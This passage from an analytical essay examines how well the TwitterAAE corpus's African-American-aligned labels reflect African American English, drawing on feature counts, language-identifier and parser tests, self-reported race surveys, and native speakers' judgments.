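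The 250 AA-aligned tweets contained 151 instances of the listed grammatical features and spellings, so at least 99 of the tweets had none. The number with none is probably higher, since a tweet with one of these features often has another. For example, "If u wit me den u pose to RESPECT ME" ("If you are with me, then you are supposed to respect me") has two missing verbs and the spelling *den*.

Those 99 or more tweets may still be AAE. They may have contained features that nobody counted, such as the *been* that places an event in the distant past. *They been left* means that they left a long time ago, and the annotation guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists this use of *been* as a feature of AAE. AAE speakers also say many things that contain no distinctive feature. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and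 Lefever (2026) took 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. A linguist found none of five common grammatical features in 37 of them. Every turn had at least five words, so each excerpt was more than twice as long as an average tweet.

The rates from the hand count may not hold for AA-aligned tweets in general. The 500 tweets average about 12 words, not counting punctuation, compared with about 10 in the whole corpus and 7 to 9 in the top two bands of the AA proportion. This suggests the sample contains more long tweets than usual, and long tweets can contain more dialect features.

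Dunlap and McCoy found much lower rates than the hand count in their sample of about 110,000 tweets from AA-aligned users. Their automatic detectors found 254.6 dropped copulas and 44.1 cases of habitual *be* per 10,000 sentences, or about 3 and 0.5 per 100 tweets. The hand count found about 18 and 4 per 100 tweets. The two teams selected their tweets differently, but I would not expect that to explain all of the gap, which is about sixfold for dropped copulas and eightfold for habitual *be*. Detectors built on general-purpose language software probably fail on spellings like *bestfrienddd*.

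Dunlap and McCoy used the same detectors on transcribed interviews with native AAE speakers and found 29.7 cases of habitual *be* per 10,000 sentences, fewer than in the tweets. Multiple negation, as in "I don't never have no problems" ("I don't ever have any problems"), was more common in the interviews, with 515 cases compared with 250 in the tweets. On these counts, the AA-aligned tweets are roughly as rich in AAE grammar as recorded AAE speech, although the mix of features is different.

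### Enrichment and correct labels

The dictionary and spelling checks use word probabilities that the model learned, so they describe the topic rather than the tweets selected with it. They still provide some evidence, because linguists had linked the spellings to AAE without using the model. The grammar checks are more independent of the model, since they count constructions in actual tweets and the model ignores word order.

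Even so, the model did use the individual words. If *gon* is associated with the African-American topic, a tweet containing it gets a higher AA proportion and then counts as evidence that AA-aligned tweets contain future *gone*. The team also found the nonstandard spellings for their search patterns, such as *gne* and *dne*, in the list of words ranked by $r_{AA}$. This is less of a problem for dropped copulas, which make up 44 of the 71 features in the hand count, because a dropped copula leaves no word for the model to use.

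All of these results show that AAE features are more common in one group of tweets than in another. The features can be much more common in a group even when many of its tweets are wrongly labelled. Habitual *be* is about 12 times as frequent in the AA-aligned subset. But by Dunlap and McCoy's count, more than 99% of the sentences in their AA-aligned sample don't contain it, so its higher frequency is very little evidence about any one of those sentences.

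Enrichment also doesn't show how much AAE the selection missed. The white-aligned subset of 2016 is almost nine times as large as the AA-aligned one. If the published ratios compare rates per tweet, the white-aligned subset contains about as many matches for *done* plus a verb as the AA-aligned subset, and about three-quarters as many for habitual *be*. Some of the matches in the white-aligned subset will be false, like "I'm done trying", and some will be by white Southerners, whose English shares several features with AAE. Others may well be AAE that the model misclassified. To find out how many, someone would have to take tweets known to be AAE and check what proportions the model gave them.

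In a 2017 footnote, Blodgett and O'Connor wrote that they hesitated to call the two sets "AAE" and "SAE" corpora, since what they had was "simply demographically correlated language models". They were less careful in the abstract of their 2018 paper, which describes its 250 AA-aligned tweets as "in AAE".

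## Tests against software, self-reported race and human readers

The checks on dialect features compared one part of the corpus with another. Other tests used outside sources: language software not trained on census data, Twitter users who had stated their own race, and AAE speakers who read the text.

### Language identification in 2016 and 2017

Blodgett and colleagues ran langid.py over both user-based subsets to measure how often language identifiers mislabel dialect as a foreign language. They also looked up the language code that Twitter's own identifier had given each tweet in 2013.

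langid.py classified 13.2% of the AA-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. Twitter's identifier rejected 8.4% and 5.9%, or 24.4% and 17.6% if a missing code counts as a rejection.

To check whether more foreign text in the AA-aligned subset explained the gap, the team read 300 of the rejected tweets, 50 for each subset under each of the three ways of counting. Only 3 were clearly in another language. In a second sample of 1,500 rejected tweets, drawn from the whole range of AA proportions, 13 were. Nearly all the rejections were therefore mistakes, apart from some tweets too short or garbled to judge.

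Programs of this kind typically look at short sequences of letters, so unusual spellings can mislead them. According to Blodgett and O'Connor, langid.py was more than 99.9% confident that "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" was Danish. (*Af* and *den* are both common Danish words.)

Length was a possible confound. Short tweets give an identifier less to work with, and tweets with very high AA proportions tend to be short. In 2017 Blodgett and O'Connor repeated the test on 20,000 tweets, which they selected one by one and sorted into four length bands, with 2,500 from each side in each band. They also added commercial services from IBM and Microsoft. The table gives the percentage of tweets classified as English, with the AA-aligned figure first:

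| Identifier | Up to 5 words | 6 to 10 | 11 to 15 | Over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 / 70.8 | 84.6 / 91.6 | 93.0 / 98.0 | 96.2 / 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 / 77.9 | 91.9 / 95.7 | 96.4 / 99.0 | 98.0 / 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 / 94.2 | 98.5 / 99.6 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 99.5 / 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 / 73.7 | 87.5 / 91.5 | 95.7 / 96.0 | 98.5 / 95.1 |

The white-aligned tweets did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so length doesn't explain the whole gap, but it does matter a lot. On tweets of more than ten words, no gap was larger than 5 points, and on the longest tweets Twitter's identifier did better on the AA-aligned ones. The paper's text gives a range of 6.6 to 19.7 points for the gaps on the shortest tweets, but langid.py's gap there was only 2.8.

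The largest gap could distort an opinion survey. An analyst who kept only tweets that Twitter's identifier classified as English would undercount very short AA-aligned tweets by 27% relative to white-aligned ones (1 − 54.0/73.7).

### Correcting the errors with the same model

Blodgett and colleagues also tried to repair langid.py. Their own model could help because its Asian topic had absorbed most of the foreign words, so text that belonged mainly to the other three topics was almost always English. The combined classifier works like this:

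1. If langid.py says a tweet is English, accept that.
2. If it says anything else, and the tweet has at least one word in the model's vocabulary, calculate the tweet's four topic proportions.
3. If the African-American, Hispanic and white proportions add up to at least 0.9, call the tweet English. Otherwise keep langid.py's answer.

Blodgett and colleagues tested it on 2.2 million geotagged tweets from 2014, which were not in the model's training data. They measured recall, the share of English tweets that a program recognises as English. Nobody could label that many tweets by hand, so they assumed that every tweet with an AA or white proportion above 0.8 was English, and that every correction was right. On those assumptions, recall rose from 80.1% to 99.5% for AA-aligned tweets and from 96.8% to 99.9% for white-aligned ones.

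The 99.5% is much less impressive than it looks, because the team used the same model to choose the test tweets and to correct the errors. Tweets in the AA-aligned test set had an AA proportion above 0.8. To be accepted as English, a tweet then needed a combined proportion of 0.9 from three topics, including the African-American topic. If the proportions were calculated the same way both times, as seems likely, any tweet with an AA proportion of 0.9 or more was certain to pass. A tweet between 0.8 and 0.9 could fail only if the Asian topic made up more than half of the remainder. The test also missed any failures on AAE that the model didn't recognise, because those tweets never entered the test set.

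The result for all 2.2 million tweets is better evidence that the repair is useful. The combined classifier accepted an extra 5.4% of them as English, or about 119,000 tweets. The team read 200 tweets from the general sample and found no errors among the 197 they could judge. But if those 200 were drawn at random from the accepted tweets, only about a dozen would have been corrections, which is a small sample for judging all of them.

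### Parsing and the problem of informal text

The other software test used parsers, programs that identify the grammatical links between words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. Blodgett and colleagues took 100 random tweets from each subset and marked the correct links by hand, but only for the main word in each tweet's first major sentence, to save effort. They shuffled the tweets and didn't tell the annotator which subset each one came from, although the wording must often have revealed it.

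SyntaxNet, whose reported results were state of the art at the time, found 64.0% of the marked links in the AA-aligned tweets and 80.4% in the white-aligned ones. Stanford's CoreNLP found 50.0% and 71.0%. Both gaps are several times their standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the small sample is not a serious problem.

These programs are about ten years old, and their scores say little about current software. More recent models still treat the corpus's tweets differently from standard English, however. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six language models judge whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral, then judge a standard English translation of the same tweet. Gemma-3 gave the same answer 84.9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 46.8%. (Some of the disagreement comes from the translations, which another language model wrote.)

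All these results are limited as evidence about the corpus's labels. They show that the AA-aligned text differs from the white-aligned text in ways that cause software errors, but not that the difference is AAE. Informal spellings would cause some of the same errors in any dialect, and matching tweets by length, as in 2017, doesn't control for spelling.

A comparison with recorded speech suggests that informality is one reason automatic filters reject AA-aligned tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters of the kind developers use to choose training text for language models. They ran them on AA-aligned tweets from the corpus, hip-hop lyrics, and transcripts from CORAAL, a collection of interviews with AAE speakers. Eleven of the 16 were more likely to keep the interviews than either the tweets or the lyrics. The interviews contain plenty of AAE but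 little of the spelling and slang found in tweets, so AAE grammar cannot be the only reason for the rejections. The interview passages were also about three times as long as the tweets, which may have made the filters more likely to keep them.

### Twitter users who stated their own race

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar collected self-reported data on race, which the corpus lacks. They paid people to complete a survey asking for their race and Twitter account, then downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each account. After excluding multiracial respondents and those who chose "other", they had 3,937 users, of whom 374 were African-American, 241 Latino, 140 Asian and 3,182 white.

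The researchers built two sets of classifiers from TwitterAAE and tested them on the survey users. For the user model, they trained classifiers to learn which words went with each group, using 26,009 people who had more than 50 tweets in the corpus, most of them with a proportion above 0.8 for the same group. For the message model, they used 50 million tweets to train classifiers that predicted a tweet's proportions from its words, then averaged the predictions over each survey user's tweets.

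The researchers measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen African-American user a higher score than a randomly chosen other user. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | African-American | Latino | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
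| Corpus, user model | 0.729 | 0.579 | 0.560 | 0.645 |
| Corpus, message model | 0.802 | 0.700 | 0.614 | 0.718 |
| Age, gender, education and income only | 0.630 | 0.638 | 0.659 | 0.618 |
| Words, trained on the survey | 0.866 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.795 |

An AUC of 0.802 for African-American users is good evidence that the African-American labels carry information about race. The classifier was trained on tweets labelled with the help of neighbourhood data, yet its ranking of new users agreed fairly well with their self-reported race. For Asian users, both corpus models did worse than a classifier that used only age, gender, education and income, which fits with the known weakness of the Asian topic. The Latino result is more surprising, because the message model did almost as well as the one trained on the survey, even though the corpus's makers didn't trust their Hispanic topic either.

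When Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar tested the user model on other users from the corpus, its average AUC over the four groups was a misleading 0.970. On the survey users, the average was 0.628. The test on corpus users was circular in the same way as Elazar and Goldberg's, because the words had helped to determine the labels.

The comparison somewhat favors the survey-trained model. That model was trained on tweets from the same pool of people it was tested on (though never the same individuals) and from the same period, whereas all the tweets in TwitterAAE date from 2013. The corpus models also only approximated the corpus's own proportions. The message model's predictions correlated with the released proportions at only 0.534, probably in part because those proportions depend on the census vector of the tweet's author, which is not available to a classifier that uses only words.

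The corpus was not built to identify an author's race. An African-American user who tweets in SAE should get a low AA proportion, but a test against self-reported race counts that as an error. The classifier that Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained on their survey could also use clues unrelated to dialect. The words that most strongly predicted an African-American user included *trayvon* and *beyonce* as well as *bout* and *naw*. Part of the classifier's advantage therefore comes from the topics people tweet about, which a dialect detector should not rely on.

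This reply holds only when people use the corpus as a collection of dialect. A study that treats AA-aligned tweets as tweets by Black people makes the same claim that the survey tested. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar advise against guesses about individuals even with their best classifier, which reached 0.884 by also using surnames.

### AAE speakers reading web pages

Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers, all with some training in linguistics or computational linguistics, to judge 1,054 texts that the 2016 model had flagged as likely AAE. The texts came from C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. The judges used a generous standard, deciding whether any part of a text had features or terms typical of the dialect.

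| Model's African-American score | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features, according to the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The model was wrong more often than right in every band, and its accuracy fell from 44.7% where its scores were lowest to 23.0% where they were highest. The judges read only about a hundred texts at each end of the scale, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. The judges also agreed well with each other on this question.

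Many of the wrongly flagged documents were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The model ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a list from a sentence. A list of rappers' names can even score higher than real AAE, because it contains fewer of the words that are equally common in SAE, which lower the score. One flagged text was in Hawaiian Creole, which also spells "that" as *dat*.

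Some of the text that contained AAE features was poor evidence of how people use the dialect. In the version of C4 that developers train on, the judges thought 51% of these texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't look human-written, and others were companies' social media posts that imitated AAE.

These results are a serious warning about using the model on web pages, but they don't give an error rate for the tweets. The model learned from tweets of about ten words, and web pages are far longer and of very different kinds. A web page also has no census vector, so its score depends almost entirely on its words. The tweets had been through filters for hashtags, links and popular accounts, which would have removed much of the equivalent spam. Only 120 of the roughly 365 million documents in C4 scored above 0.9, so even a very rare kind of junk page could account for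 the highest scores.

The same problem affects another result in that paper. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of their 16 filters were more likely to remove AAE web pages than pages in white mainstream English. The pages came from a different collection and scored at least 0.8. In C4, only about 30% of the pages above that score had any AAE features. If the other collection is similar, most of the supposed AAE pages that the filters removed had no AAE features.

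### AAE speakers reading the tweets

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* comes closer to the test that the corpus needs, because three native AAE speakers judged a sample of its TwitterAAE tweets. The paper wrongly describes the corpus as tweets from African-American accounts that its makers found through location and "network analysis". Blodgett and colleagues did not analyse networks of contacts, and they labelled language rather than accounts.

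Three judges said whether each tweet sounded like natural AAE, something that they or someone they knew might say or write. All three gave the same answer for 81.0% of 1,000 tweets in an earlier version of the paper, and for 87.0% of 2,000 tweets in a later revision. These figures include tweets that all three judges called unnatural, so they don't measure the share of tweets that sounded natural.

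The paper does not report how many tweets the judges found natural, but the earlier version gives enough information for a rough estimate. It reports a kappa of 0.488 for this question. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, and chance agreement is higher when most answers are the same. Suppose that there were only two answers, natural and not natural:

- All three judges agreed on 81% of tweets. On the other 19%, two agreed and one did not, so one pair in three matched. Agreement between pairs was therefore 0.81 + 0.19/3, or about 0.873.
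- A kappa of 0.488 then implies chance agreement of (0.873 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488), or about 0.75.
- If *p* is the share of the more common answer, chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That comes to 0.75 when *p* is about 0.86.

So about 86% of the judgements gave the same answer, presumably "natural". The same arithmetic gives 98% for whether the translations kept the tweet's sentiment, which matches the paper's figure. The naturalness estimate is less certain because judges could also choose a middle option, "somewhat natural / mixed", and the result depends on how the team counted it.

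If the estimate is about right, it is the most favourable evidence so far from human readers. It also fits Dunlap and McCoy's counts, in which the AA-aligned tweets were about as rich in AAE grammar as interviews with native speakers. But the estimate probably overstates how much of the AA-aligned text AAE speakers would recognise as their dialect, because the team kept only tweets of at least ten words, which are longer than most AA-aligned tweets and have more room for dialect features. Filtering the 830,000 tweets in the 2016 subset this way should also have left far more than the team's 17,495, so the team probably started from a smaller sample, and it is unclear how representative that sample was.

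The form also encouraged a favourable answer. It introduced every tweet as "the original AAE tweet" and had no option for ordinary English that is not AAE. One tweet that the paper calls recognisably AAE includes the sentence "I wanna disprove any negatives I brought to me and my family's name". Its only nonstandard spelling is *wanna*, which Americans of every background use. A judge could reasonably say that someone they know might write this, and the answer would be counted as natural AAE. The judges saw no white-aligned tweets, so nobody knows how many of those they would also have accepted.
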